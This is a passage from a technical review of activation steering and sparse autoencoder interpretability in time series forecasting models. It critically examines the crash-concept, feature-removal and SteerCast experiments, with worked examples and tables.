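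The abstract also claims that the length of the hidden vector increases with the severity of the shock. The reported results are forecasts and cosine similarities, not vector lengths, so they do not test this claim directly.

### Similarity between crashes

Sanyal and colleagues' other evidence for a crash concept comes from the cosine similarity between Toto's hidden states for different periods, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

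| Pair of periods | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 crash, 2017 calm | −0.311 | −0.194 | 0.327 | 0.562 | 0.741 |
| 2000 crash, 2019 calm | −0.416 | −0.228 | 0.240 | 0.533 | 0.684 |
| 2000 crash, 2008 crash | 0.193 | 0.471 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| 2008 crash, 2020 crash | 0.152 | 0.439 | 0.882 | 0.938 | 0.957 |

They interpret the high similarity between crashes as a shared crash concept that becomes more stable with depth. Two crashes are more alike than a crash and a calm period at every layer, but crashes and calm periods also become more alike with depth. The 2008 crash's cosine similarity with the 2000 crash exceeds its similarity with the 2017 calm period by 0.67 at layer 2, 0.59 at layer 5 and only 0.23 at layer 11. By this measure, later layers separate crashes from calm periods less clearly.

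Sanyal and colleagues' descriptions also conflict. They write on their conference poster that opposing regimes become "increasingly orthogonal" in deeper layers, but a cosine of 0.741 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, far from a right angle.

A large component shared by all hidden states could inflate these cosines, as it could for the sums of concept vectors in Chronos. The table also doesn't compare two calm periods, such as 2017 and 2019. If their cosine were 0.96 at layer 11, the similarity between crashes would show only that similar series have similar hidden states.

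### A crash, or a steep and noisy fall

Sanyal and colleagues distinguish crashes from simple patterns such as trends, describing a crash as a whole event with panic-driven volatility and cascading declines. But the models may simply be responding to a falling trend and large daily changes. All three calm windows rose, while the 2000 and 2008 windows fell steeply, so the labels "calm" and "crash" largely coincide with "rising" and "falling".

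The models could easily pick up both properties. Pandey and colleagues found that Chronos and MOMENT represent slopes in early layers and changes in variance in deeper ones. In Chronos, volatility is visible even in the tokens. The spacing between neighbouring bins is about 0.7% of the window's average price, so in a calm market the token often stays the same between days. In autumn 2008, when the index often moved by several percent in a day, the token would have jumped by several bins.

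The simpler explanation also fits the ranking of the historical crashes. In the cross-crash experiments, the 2000 statistics produced sharper declines than the 2008 statistics, and the 2020 statistics softened the forecast. The overall changes in the index follow the same order, and the index ended the 2020 window higher than it began. The first half of that window contains the crash and the second half is mostly recovery, so one of its two Toto patches describes a rising market. A model that only follows trends would therefore produce a milder forecast.

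The synthetic test also supports the simpler explanation. In a jump-diffusion series, each day's change is independent of the day before, so one decline never triggers another. These series still produced downturns. The models may also represent cascading declines, but the downturns do not require it.

Toto's training data also make it less likely that the model has a concept specific to stock market crashes. Sanyal and colleagues ask what a model learns when it is "pretrained on decades of market data", which does not describe Toto well. According to Cohen and colleagues, 43% of its training mixture comes from monitoring Datadog's computer systems and about a third is synthetic. The public datasets include exchange rates, but also weather and bicycle use. The training data probably include many sudden drops in server metrics, so any concept Toto has may be of sharp falls in general.

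One way to test whether the transplant carries more than trend and volatility is to shuffle the daily percentage changes in a crash window and use the resulting series as the source. The shuffled series has the same start and end, and the same daily changes in a different order. If it lowers the forecast as much as the real crash does, the model is not using the order. Reversing the window in time would test the role of direction, because the index would then rise about as sharply as it fell.

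The experiments also need a source that should have no effect, such as the calm period from 2007 transplanted into the calm period from 2017. Otherwise, a change in the forecast could come from replacing the hidden states with those of any source. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* used randomly chosen sources for comparison in its burstiness experiment on Toto. The bursty sources gave a burstier forecast than the random ones in 48% of cases when they made up a quarter of the blended hidden states, 43% when they made up half, and 39% when they replaced the original states entirely. The random sources were not matched on other properties, so this does not prove that Toto ignores burstiness.

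*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) applies a stricter test to a related claim. It studies a model that reads messages about buy and sell orders from simulated markets, so the researchers know the hidden settings that define each market regime. They trained linear probes to recover these settings from the model's hidden states, and compared the results with probes on an untrained copy of the network and on 22 summary statistics of the same messages. They conclude that the model picks up the regime before it shows in the summary statistics, but they leave editing the hidden states to future work. For stock market crashes, the equivalent baseline would be the slope and volatility of each window. Hidden states that separated crashes from equally steep and volatile declines would be much better evidence of a crash concept than the transplants so far.

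## Steering with features from sparse autoencoders

Steering matrices and transplanted statistics come from whole series, so each one combines all the differences between those series. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state into learned features, so a researcher can remove or strengthen one feature without changing the others. Most of the detailed results for time series models come from removing features and measuring how much worse the forecasts get, whereas steering requires strengthening them.

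### Removing and raising a feature

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original state. In a TopK SAE,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training fits the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec by minimising the squared difference between x and x̂. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in hidden space, so x̂ is the fixed offset b_dec plus k of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

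Suppose a hidden state is (1, 2, 0.3), each of three features reads and writes one of these numbers, the offsets are zero and k = 2. (Real SAEs usually have many more features than the hidden state has numbers.) The activations are then (1, 2, 0), and the reconstruction loses the 0.3. A researcher can patch an edit back into the model by replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction, or by adding only the change to the original state:

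| Edit | Activations | Edited reconstruction | Original state plus the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0.3) |
| remove feature 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.3) |
| multiply feature 2 by 5 | (1, 10, 0) | (1, 10, 0) | (1, 10, 0.3) |
| multiply feature 3 by 5 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0.3) |
| set feature 3 to 4 | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 4.3) |

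In the third column, the model loses the 0.3 even when the researcher edits nothing. The last column avoids this error by using x + (z′ − z)d, where z and z′ are the feature's old and new activations and d is its direction. This is ordinary steering with a learned direction instead of a difference between classes.

Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, as the fourth row shows. A flat series may not activate any seasonality feature, so adding a cycle to it requires setting one to a chosen value. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) describes this edit, known as clamping, for features of the language model Gemma 3.

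### Labelled features in Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Anurag Mishra trained TopK SAEs at six points in Chronos-T5-Large: after encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, after decoder blocks 11 and 23, and at the output of decoder block 11's cross-attention. Blocks are numbered from 0, so block 23 is the last. Each SAE maps a 1,024-dimensional hidden state to 8,192 features and keeps the 64 largest activations (k = 64).

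To label the features, Mishra ran synthetic series with known properties through Chronos and correlated each feature's activations with those properties. The 82.8% of features with only weak correlations stayed unlabelled. The table shows some of the counts for the encoder.

| | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonality features | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| Upward level shift features | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
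| Upward trend features | 48 | 220 | 228 |
| Downward trend features | 11 | 16 | 89 |
| Share of features with any label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Share of features that are ever active | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so block 23 has more labelled features mainly because more of its features are in use. The number of seasonality features rises by more than this can explain, since they make up 2% of the labelled features in block 11 and 29% in block 23.

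The number of features is a poor measure of how well a layer represents seasonality, because an SAE can split one property into many features, such as one for each period or each part of a cycle. 45 features may be enough to represent seasonality well. If the SAE for block 23 splits seasonality this finely, raising one of its 1,439 features might affect only one kind of cycle.

Mishra's labels also need a comparison with an untrained network. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. Some of the labels could therefore reflect patterns in the synthetic series that even an untrained network would preserve.

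Another common way to label a feature is to remove a property from the input and see whether the feature responds. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how the size of the edit can distort this test. They compared removing the 8–12 Hz alpha band from brain recordings with removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed how often features were active by 7.33 times as much, on average, as removing the other band. But the alpha band contains more of the signal, so removing it was a larger edit. When they made the two edits equally large, the ratio fell to 1.42, and eight of the 27 combinations no longer responded more to alpha.

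Trends carry the same risk, since a steep trend can account for most of a series' variance. Removing it could disturb many features unrelated to trend.

Cao and colleagues also found that features selected for their response to alpha removal had a slightly negative average correlation (−0.073) with alpha power in unedited recordings. A feature's response to removal therefore does not show whether the feature rises or falls with the property, which a researcher needs to know before steering with it.

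### 392 removals

Mishra then removed features one at a time from the three encoder blocks while Chronos forecast ETT, a dataset of readings from electricity transformers. Every one of the 392 removals raised the CRPS, the error score for probabilistic forecasts. The last column of the table shows the CRPS as Mishra removed features cumulatively, starting with one.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise | CRPS during cumulative removal |
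|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

The results support only part of Mishra's conclusion that Chronos uses every tested feature and relies more on block 11's detection of abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

The main problem is the baseline. Each removal replaces the hidden state with an edited reconstruction, and Mishra subtracts a score called "CRPS_original". If this is the score of the untouched model, each result combines two costs:

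rise in CRPS = cost of the reconstruction + cost of removing the feature

In the larger test of block 23, the autoencoder's reconstruction seems to account for almost all of the increase in CRPS. Removing each of the 200 features individually raised CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. If each feature really contributed that much, removing all 200 together should have made the forecasts far worse, but CRPS stayed near 3.59. The results would make sense if the untouched model scored about 1.2, the reconstruction raised this to about 3.6, and removing features made almost no difference.

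The largest effect in block 11 is harder to explain by reconstruction error. Only 64 of the 8,192 features are active on any token, so removing a typical feature should do little, and the median rise of 1.26 is a rough estimate of the effect of reconstruction error. Subtracting it leaves a rise of 37.35 for the most damaging feature, number 4616. Some features in block 11 may therefore matter a great deal, but the results do not support the claim that every tested feature matters.

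The size of that effect is uncertain. The tests of 64 features used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts, while the larger test used 1,024 stretches and eight forecasts. In block 23, the largest rise was 11.65 in the smaller test but 2.44 in the larger one, even though the larger test should have included the same 64 features. Mishra ranked features by the length of their decoder directions, so the top 64 should be in both tests. Mishra ran only the smaller test on blocks 5 and 11.

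Removing feature 4616 alone also implies a CRPS of about 40, but removing 64 features from the same block gave 25.32. Either some removals offset the damage from others, or at least one of the estimates is unreliable.

Mishra does not report labels for the removed features, so the results do not show which patterns the important ones represent. Block 11 has many level-shift features, but feature 4616 might not be one of them. The forecast depends completely on block 23, despite its flat score, because the decoder receives information about the history only through that block's output. The 200 removed features are a small and apparently dispensable part of that output.

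The result for feature 4616 can be reconciled with Bao and colleagues' finding that middle layers are the easiest to remove, because the two edits remove different things. Skipping block 11 removes only the update that this block adds to the residual stream. Removing a feature after block 11 also erases what the embedding and all earlier blocks contributed along that feature's direction. A middle layer can therefore add little even when the stream passing through it contains information that the forecast needs.

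### Amplified features in a small PatchTST

Yıldırım used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations inside the feed-forward network of a one-layer PatchTST. PatchTST is a transformer that takes patches of a time series as input and is trained separately on each dataset. For each of eight datasets and four forecast lengths, Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active features by five. The mean absolute change in the forecasts averaged 0.031 and was at most 0.061, on data standardised to a standard deviation of 1.

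These shifts are small as steering effects. If the average shift were a sine wave, its amplitude would be about 0.05, compared with 1.41 for a standardised wave. They are more substantial relative to the model's errors. The largest shift, on electricity data, was nearly a quarter of the model's mean absolute error of 0.262.

Reconstruction error was much less of a problem here. Yıldırım measured its effect separately by running the model on unedited reconstructions. This raised the squared error by 2.89% for the shortest electricity forecasts and slightly lowered it on several other datasets.

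The two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Chronos experiment | PatchTST experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers | 1 layer |
| Training data | large mixed collection | one dataset per model |
| Place of the edit | residual stream | inside the feed-forward network |
| Choice of features | longest decoder directions | highest total activation |
| Edit | remove one feature | multiply ten features by 5 |
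| Measure | rise in CRPS | distance between forecasts |

Where the edit is made could explain much of the difference. In PatchTST, the residual stream carries the patch embeddings and the attention output past the feed-forward network, so an edit inside that network leaves this information intact. In Chronos, the edited state replaces the residual stream itself, so no information bypasses the edit, and the twelve encoder blocks after block 11 can amplify the damage done there.

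Chronos may also depend more on specialised features than PatchTST does, because it has to handle a much wider range of series. Yıldırım found that a one-layer PatchTST forecasts about as well as published deeper versions on most of the benchmarks, and that enlarging the SAE eightfold changed the forecasting error by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concludes that these benchmarks don't require a model to pack many features into few dimensions.

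The choice of features also affects steering. The most active features may respond to something common to nearly every patch, while a rarely active feature for sudden jumps could have a much larger effect when a jump occurs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites evidence that the success of SAE steering in language models depends strongly on which features researchers select.

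The size of the edit does not explain the small shifts, because multiplying a feature by five adds four times its original contribution, whereas removing it subtracts that contribution once. If the forecast responded proportionally, amplifying the features would have four times the effect of removing them. The figures 38.61 and 0.031 cannot be compared, because they measure different things in different units.

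### Testing fidelity, meaning and effect separately

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, propose a set of tests called TSEVAL that would catch several of these problems. It keeps six questions apart:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How closely does the SAE reconstruct the hidden state? |
| Coherence | Is a feature active in consistent variables and situations? |
| Physical calibration | Does its activation follow a measurable property, such as slope or volatility? |
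| Forecast sensitivity | How much does the forecast error change without the feature? |
| Hidden-state control | Does the same edit work directly on the original hidden state? |
| Input baselines | Does the feature add anything to methods that find important input values? |

For forecast sensitivity, Liu and Xie compare two reconstructions:

sensitivity = average of [error(x̂ without the feature) − error(x̂)]

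Both terms contain the reconstruction error, so the error no longer counts as an effect of the feature. If the above reading of the Chronos numbers is correct, this formula would give values close to zero for the 200 features in block 23. The hidden-state control instead subtracts the feature's contribution from the original state, as in the last column of the toy example.

Liu and Xie also designed an SAE, called TSAE, for models that forecast several variables. Some of its features are shared by all variables, and others are specific to one. A gate determines whether each feature is active, and the feature's strength is calculated separately because penalising the strength directly would shrink it. Another penalty applies when features switch on or off between similar neighbouring patches.

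That penalty could help with steering, since a trend or cycle extends over many patches. With TSAE, neighbouring patches in three ETT datasets shared 25.7%, 54.0% and 67.6% of the features in their combined top-24 lists, compared with 18.4%, 42.4% and 45.6% with a standard SAE. Even with TSAE, most of the strongest features in the first dataset changed from one patch to the next. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) goes further for hospital records by giving every feature its own learned time windows.

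In tests on PatchTST, TSAE reconstructed hidden states more accurately than four other SAEs on all four datasets. But on one dataset, the SAE with the least accurate reconstruction had the features that best matched physical properties, with an average correlation of 0.752, compared with 0.571 for TSAE. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee features that a user can name.

Of the few features Liu and Xie examined individually, two that are shared by all variables correlated with the absolute slope of a patch, at 0.74 and 0.72. On three ETT datasets, removing such slope-related features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing features that were less related to slope but active about equally often. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

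These comparisons are fairer than Mishra's, but they match features by how often they are active, not by how far removing them moves the hidden state. The slope-related features might have larger activations, which would make removing them a larger edit. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in brain recordings. Absolute slope also doesn't distinguish rising patches from falling ones, so the correlation doesn't show which way the forecast would turn if a researcher increased the feature's activation.

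### From removal to steering

*TimeSAE*, a paper on MOMENT, provides the most direct evidence for steering. It reports that raising specific features shifts forecasts predictably and linearly. (Oublal and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which learns concepts from the input series rather than hidden states.) The MOMENT SAE explains 79% of the variance in the hidden states, so replacing a state with its reconstruction would discard the other 21%. Adding only the change in the feature to the original state avoids that loss.

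A linear shift alone is weak evidence that a feature represents a trend or a cycle. For a small enough addition, a smooth model responds almost proportionally to any direction d:

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + αJd

Here f is the rest of the model, h is the hidden state, α is the steering strength and J describes how the output responds to small changes in h. Doubling α doubles the shift in the output even if the direction d is random, so the shape of the shift, Jd, is more informative. It should be a line for a trend feature and a wave for a seasonality feature.

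In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found sparse features in the newer model Chronos-2 that align with coherent temporal patterns. They describe the work as an initial step. Alignment alone does not show that raising seasonality features would add a cycle to the forecast, but a researcher could test this in earlier layers. The result could help explain why forecasts from Chronos-2 stayed flat when Zhou and colleagues steered its final layer.

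Removing a feature from a model's activations cannot show whether raising it would add a pattern to the forecast. Suppose a seasonality feature activates a copying head like those that Bao and colleagues identified. Removing the feature on a seasonal series would take the cycle out of the forecast, but raising it on a flat series would add no cycle, because the head would have none to copy.

If many features carry the same seasonal information, removing one changes nothing because the others still carry it, but strongly raising one feature's activation might still produce a cycle. The seasonality features in block 23 of Chronos could therefore be good steering targets even if removing them one by one has no measurable effect.

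Cycles raise a further difficulty, because a feature may represent one part of a cycle, such as the peak. Setting it to the same high value at every token would mark the whole series as a peak. To write a wave, a researcher would have to vary the value over time. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) describes a related approach for models that simulate fluids, which rotates pairs of oscillating features instead of raising one. If two features follow sin θ and cos θ, rotating them by an angle δ turns the first into

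sin θ cos δ + cos θ sin δ = sin(θ + δ)

This rotation moves the peaks of an existing oscillation without changing its height. It cannot start a cycle on a flat series, because the two values it rotates are both zero and stay zero.

A researcher could test whether Mishra's seasonality labels are useful for steering by setting the features with those labels to several values on flat series. Only the resulting change would be added to the hidden state, and a wave would be fitted to each forecast. Features with other labels should serve as controls, with additions of the same length. If the seasonality features produced taller waves than the controls, and the waves grew with the chosen value, the labels would describe both when the features are active and how they affect a forecast.

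## Steering to correct forecast errors

Steering can also aim at accuracy instead of a chosen pattern. *SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pushes a forecaster toward the hidden states it would have reached if its forecast had been right. The right forecast for a new series is unknown, so the method takes corrections from similar histories in the training data, where the true continuation is known. It works on decoder-only models.

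*Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, similar method for language models. The method stores the difference between the hidden states for a source text and a target text, and looks up new vectors every few tokens. SteerCast looks up its correction only once, before the forecast begins.

### Building and applying a correction

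SteerCast treats each variable as a separate series and works as follows:

1. For each training window, the model forecasts the continuation.
2. The model then reads the history twice more, once followed by its own forecast and once by the true continuation. After each layer, the program records the hidden state at the last token.
3. The program subtracts one from the other, Δ = h(history + truth) − h(history + forecast), and stores Δ with a key. The key is the average of the final layer's hidden states over the history.
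4. For a new history, the program finds the k stored keys at the smallest distance and averages their Δ.
5. At every layer and every forecasting step, it adds a scaled version of this average to the hidden state.

The last step uses two formulas:

h′ = h + λα Δ/‖Δ‖

α = 0.1 + max(0, 0.1 − cos(h, Δ))^1.25

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the correction a length of 1. The gate α makes the push stronger when the hidden state points away from the correction. Suppose two neighbours have the corrections (2, 6) and (4, 2). Their average is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) after normalisation. With λ = 0.01, the push depends on the current hidden state:

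| Hidden state | Cosine with the correction | Gate α | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| (−6, −8) | −1 | 1.23 | 0.0123 |

Normalisation keeps the pushes small but discards useful information about the size of the correction. If the model forecast a neighbour almost perfectly, that neighbour's Δ is tiny, yet normalisation stretches it to the same length as a large correction. It does the same to the small correction that remains when several neighbours' corrections nearly cancel.

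### Why a constant push fails over long forecasts

A decoder-only model feeds its forecast values back in as inputs, so steering at one step affects later steps. Suppose a hidden state starts 1 unit below the right value, steering adds 0.25 at each step, and each addition carries forward in full. After f steps the error is 0.25f − 1. It reaches zero at step 4, but by step 20 the state is 4 units too high.

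The gate is meant to prevent this by weakening the push once the hidden state points along the correction. However, it depends on the angle between the two, not on the remaining gap. Suppose the right hidden state is (20, 0), the current one is (20, −1), and the correction points along (0, 1). The gate starts at about 0.19 and is still about 0.16 once the gap has closed. It never falls below 0.1, so the push never stops.

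The number of pushes varies greatly between models. *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads one value per token, so a 720-step forecast covers 720 tokens. Timer-XL has patches of 96 values, according to *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026), and needs only eight. Do and colleagues use λ = 0.01 for both. (Time-MoE can output up to 64 values in one pass, which would reduce the number of pushes.)

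### Correcting an error and adding a concept

Wiliński and colleagues choose the trend or cycle in advance. SteerCast's correction differs from one history to the next, without anyone choosing a pattern, and is judged by whether it lowers forecast error. The correction may contain some trend, a change of level or something with no simple description, so a user can't ask for "more trend". The values of λ are not comparable between the two methods, because in concept steering λ multiplies a class difference that can have any length.

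SteerCast may suit some errors better than others. If a model underestimates a trend, its error keeps the same sign throughout the forecast, and a push in one direction can help. If it gets the phase of a cycle wrong by δ, the error is

sin θ − sin(θ − δ) = 2 sin(δ/2) cos(θ − δ/2)

This is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half. SteerCast stores only the difference at the last token but adds it at every step, so a correction that suits the end of the window could do harm half a cycle earlier. The model's later layers might instead turn the correction into a shift of the whole wave. No experiment tests which of these happens. Sorting test windows by the kind of error and measuring the gain for each would be one way to check. Comparing the stored corrections with steering vectors for trend and periodicity from the same model would also show how much of either concept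 they contain.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Do and colleagues tested SteerCast on fine-tuned versions of Time-MoE, Timer-XL and TimesFM. The ten datasets include four sets of electricity transformer readings (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2), exchange rates, weather, US births and sunspots. Most forecasts covered 96 to 720 steps. In one setting the history grew with the forecast length, from 512 to 3,072 steps. In the other it stayed at 512, and a single database built for 96-step forecasts served every length. (The short Illness dataset used smaller values.)

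They compared SteerCast with fine-tuning alone and with two other retrieval methods, RAF and RAFT. RAF (Tire, Taga and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*) puts retrieved examples in front of the input. RAFT uses the values that followed similar stretches of history. The table counts the 30 combinations of dataset and model by mean squared error (MSE).

| | Varying history | Fixed history |
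|---|---|---|
| Lowest or tied for lowest of the four methods | 25 | 24 |
| Lower error than fine-tuning alone | 26 | 27 |
| Same error as fine-tuning alone | 1 | 0 |
| Higher error than fine-tuning alone | 3 | 3 |

With a fixed history, SteerCast reduced MSE by 5.1% on average compared with fine-tuning and by 2.7% compared with RAFT. The reported scores give nearly the same average for each model, but the typical gain differs:

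| Change in MSE, fixed history | Time-MoE | Timer-XL | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.1% | −5.1% | −5.2% |
| Median | −2.7% | −2.3% | −4.9% |
| Best dataset | −17.8% (US Births) | −18.8% (Exchange) | −7.1% (US Births) |
| Worst dataset | +0.8% (ETTm2) | +0.2% (Illness) | −4.0% (ETTm2) |

Averages over forecast lengths also hide some cases where steering made forecasts worse. For Time-MoE on ETTh2, steering cut the 720-step error from 1.002 to 0.745 but raised the 192-step error from 0.315 to 0.395.

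Do and colleagues report no error bars, because fine-tuning every model several times would have taken too much compute. Gains of 1% or 2% could therefore be smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs. Their summary and detailed tables also give different errors for TimesFM with varying history. On Exchange, for example, the error falls from 0.503 to 0.485 in one table and from 0.455 to 0.436 in the other.

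### Weak baselines

A larger problem is that some of the fine-tuned models were poor to begin with. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Time-MoE themselves for one epoch. The table compares their results for the smallest version with those from SteerCast.

| MSE, varying history | Fine-tuned by Shi and colleagues | Fine-tuned for SteerCast | With SteerCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
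| ETTm1 | 0.345 | 0.350 | 0.345 |
| ETTm2 | 0.271 | 0.367 | 0.339 |
| Weather | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.242 |

On these datasets, steering at best makes up for the weaker fine-tuning. On ETTm2, even the steered model does worse than the same small Time-MoE without fine-tuning, which scored 0.317.

SteerCast's own results show the same problem for TimesFM. On 96-step ETTh1 forecasts, the pretrained model had an error of 0.396. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.450, and steering lowered it only to 0.426.

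Timer-XL's baseline on ETTh1 looks weaker still, at 0.681 with varying history and 0.641 with fixed history. *One Patch, Three Roles* (2026) cites a score of 0.409 that Timer-XL's developers obtained after training it on that dataset. *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment* (2026) lists 0.404, in a table whose Time-MoE scores match those Shi and colleagues obtained without fine-tuning. The tests use different history lengths, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

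Steering also helped some models that had not been fine-tuned. With 96-step forecasts, it lowered the error in five of six tests. The error fell most for Time-MoE on ETTh2, from 0.302 to 0.289. In the remaining test, on Weather, it rose from 0.159 to 0.161. These tests avoid the problem of poor fine-tuning, although SteerCast still uses the true continuations in the training set.

### Layers, strength and the gate

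Steering every layer worked best. For Time-MoE on ETTh1, the average error was 0.407 without steering and 0.394 with all layers steered. Steering only the first, middle or last layer gave errors of 0.403, 0.406 and 0.402. However, λ stayed at 0.01, so the single-layer versions received much less steering in total. A fairer test would use a larger λ for them.

On all four ETT datasets, λ = 0.01 gave the lowest error, while 0.05 and 0.1 made forecasts much worse, especially long ones. Do and colleagues suggest that these larger values push the hidden states outside the range that occurred during training.

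Even at 0.01, the effect builds up. In 720-step ETTh1 forecasts, the steered and unsteered hidden states differed by 3.3% of the unsteered state's length at the first token and by 27.7% at the last. Most states stayed within the usual range. The share inside an ellipsoid fitted to 95% of the training states fell from 95.6% to 93.4% with steering, and from 95.5% to 94.9% without it. An ellipsoid is a crude description of that range, so this is only weak evidence that the steered states remain normal.

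To test the gate, Do and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 0.1:

| Time-MoE, fixed history | No steering | Constant 0.1 | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, average | 0.407 | 0.410 | 0.394 |
| ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.473 | 0.500 | 0.441 |
| ETTh2, average | 0.537 | 0.527 | 0.488 |
| ETTh2, 720 steps | 1.002 | 0.920 | 0.745 |

They read this as evidence that uniform steering builds up errors over long forecasts. But 0.1 is the lowest value the gate can take, so the constant version never steers a given hidden state more strongly than the full version does. On ETTh2, the constant version's results look like those of weaker steering. The ETTh1 results fit their explanation better, since constant steering did worse than no steering. Setting the constant to the gate's average value would separate the benefit of adapting the steering from the benefit of making it stronger.

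### Does the direction matter?

Any small disturbance might happen to improve a poorly tuned model, so Do and colleagues also tested other directions. They used the same windows, gate and λ for each, with 96-step forecasts:

| Direction added | ETTh2 | US Births |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.297 | 0.428 |
| SteerCast | 0.287 | 0.368 |
| Average of all stored corrections | 0.291 | 0.412 |
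| Correction retrieved for another history | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Difference between two forecasts' hidden states | 0.303 | 0.431 |

The last direction uses forecasts for two random training windows but not their true continuations. Steering with it made both results slightly worse, so adding a direction of this kind does not help by itself. SteerCast also did better than the shuffled corrections on both datasets, which supports matching corrections to histories.

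Matching matters much more on US Births, where the average correction achieves only about a quarter of SteerCast's gain, than on ETTh2, where it achieves 60%. Much of the benefit on ETTh2 may therefore come from fixing an error that the model makes on most series. Consistent with this, Do and colleagues reduced the average error on ETTh2 from 0.537 to 0.499 by steering with a database built from ETTh1. ETTh2's own database reduced it to 0.488.

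A general error would also explain why shuffled corrections still helped on US Births, since each one contains some of the average correction along with details from the wrong history.

Do and colleagues caution that these controls do not isolate the effect of direction, because the gate can give different directions different effective strengths. The results also do not identify a causal mechanism inside the model, and SteerCast might simply interpolate between the errors of similar histories. The control without true continuations not only removes those continuations but also pairs two unrelated histories. Comparing two different forecasts for the same history would avoid this second change.

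### Correcting the output instead

If SteerCast mainly reuses past errors, correcting the forecast directly may be simpler. Do and colleagues first tried mixing the fine-tuned forecast with the average continuation of four similar histories, giving the retrieved values a weight of 0.1. Over nine datasets, this gave an average error of 0.613, compared with 0.542 for SteerCast. However, this baseline is easy to beat, because it did worse than the fine-tuned model alone, which averaged 0.583.

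They then added the retrieved forecast errors to the output, multiplied by a weight β:

| Time-MoE, 96 steps | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no correction) | 0.345 | 0.300 | 0.191 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.348 | 0.299 | 0.195 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.360 | 0.244 |
| β = 1 | 0.815 | 0.576 | 0.376 |
| SteerCast | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.191 |

These scores reveal how similar the retrieved errors were to the errors that needed correcting. The MSE after correction is

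MSE(β) = M − 2βC + β²V

where M is the original MSE, V is the mean square of the retrieved errors, and C is the average product of the retrieved and actual errors. Fitting this curve to the scores gives a correlation, C/√(MV), of about 0.02 on ETTh1, 0.06 on ETTh2 and −0.08 on ETTm2. Similar histories therefore had almost unrelated errors, which is awkward for a method that assumes the opposite. Even the best β would lower the ETTh2 error only to about 0.299, so SteerCast's 0.290 must come from something other than copying a neighbour's error.

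The number of neighbours may be part of the problem. The correction for the two ETTh datasets used only one neighbour, whose error includes a lot of noise. *RATL* (He, Cang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 64 past errors and gets much better results from correcting the output. A small trained network weights the errors separately for each variable and each block of eight forecast steps, and can also set the correction to zero.

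With iTransformer, a model trained separately on each dataset, RATL reduced MSE by 9.57% on average over 52 settings and three random seeds. It improved 48 settings, tied in two and did worse in two. A plain weighted average of the 64 errors already gave a 7.19% reduction, although it made forecasts worse on ETTh2, ETTm2, Exchange and Weather. These results show that correcting the output can work, which Do and colleagues say their comparison does not rule out. The averages do not show whether RATL or SteerCast is better, because the models and most of the datasets differ.

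The two comparisons RATL lost were both on long exchange-rate forecasts. He et al. suggest that exchange rates lack stable cycles and react to outside shocks, so similar histories can lead to different errors. SteerCast improved all three models on the Exchange dataset, but for Timer-XL most of the gain came from 720-step forecasts, where the fine-tuned model's error was very high (1.232).

### When no similar history is available

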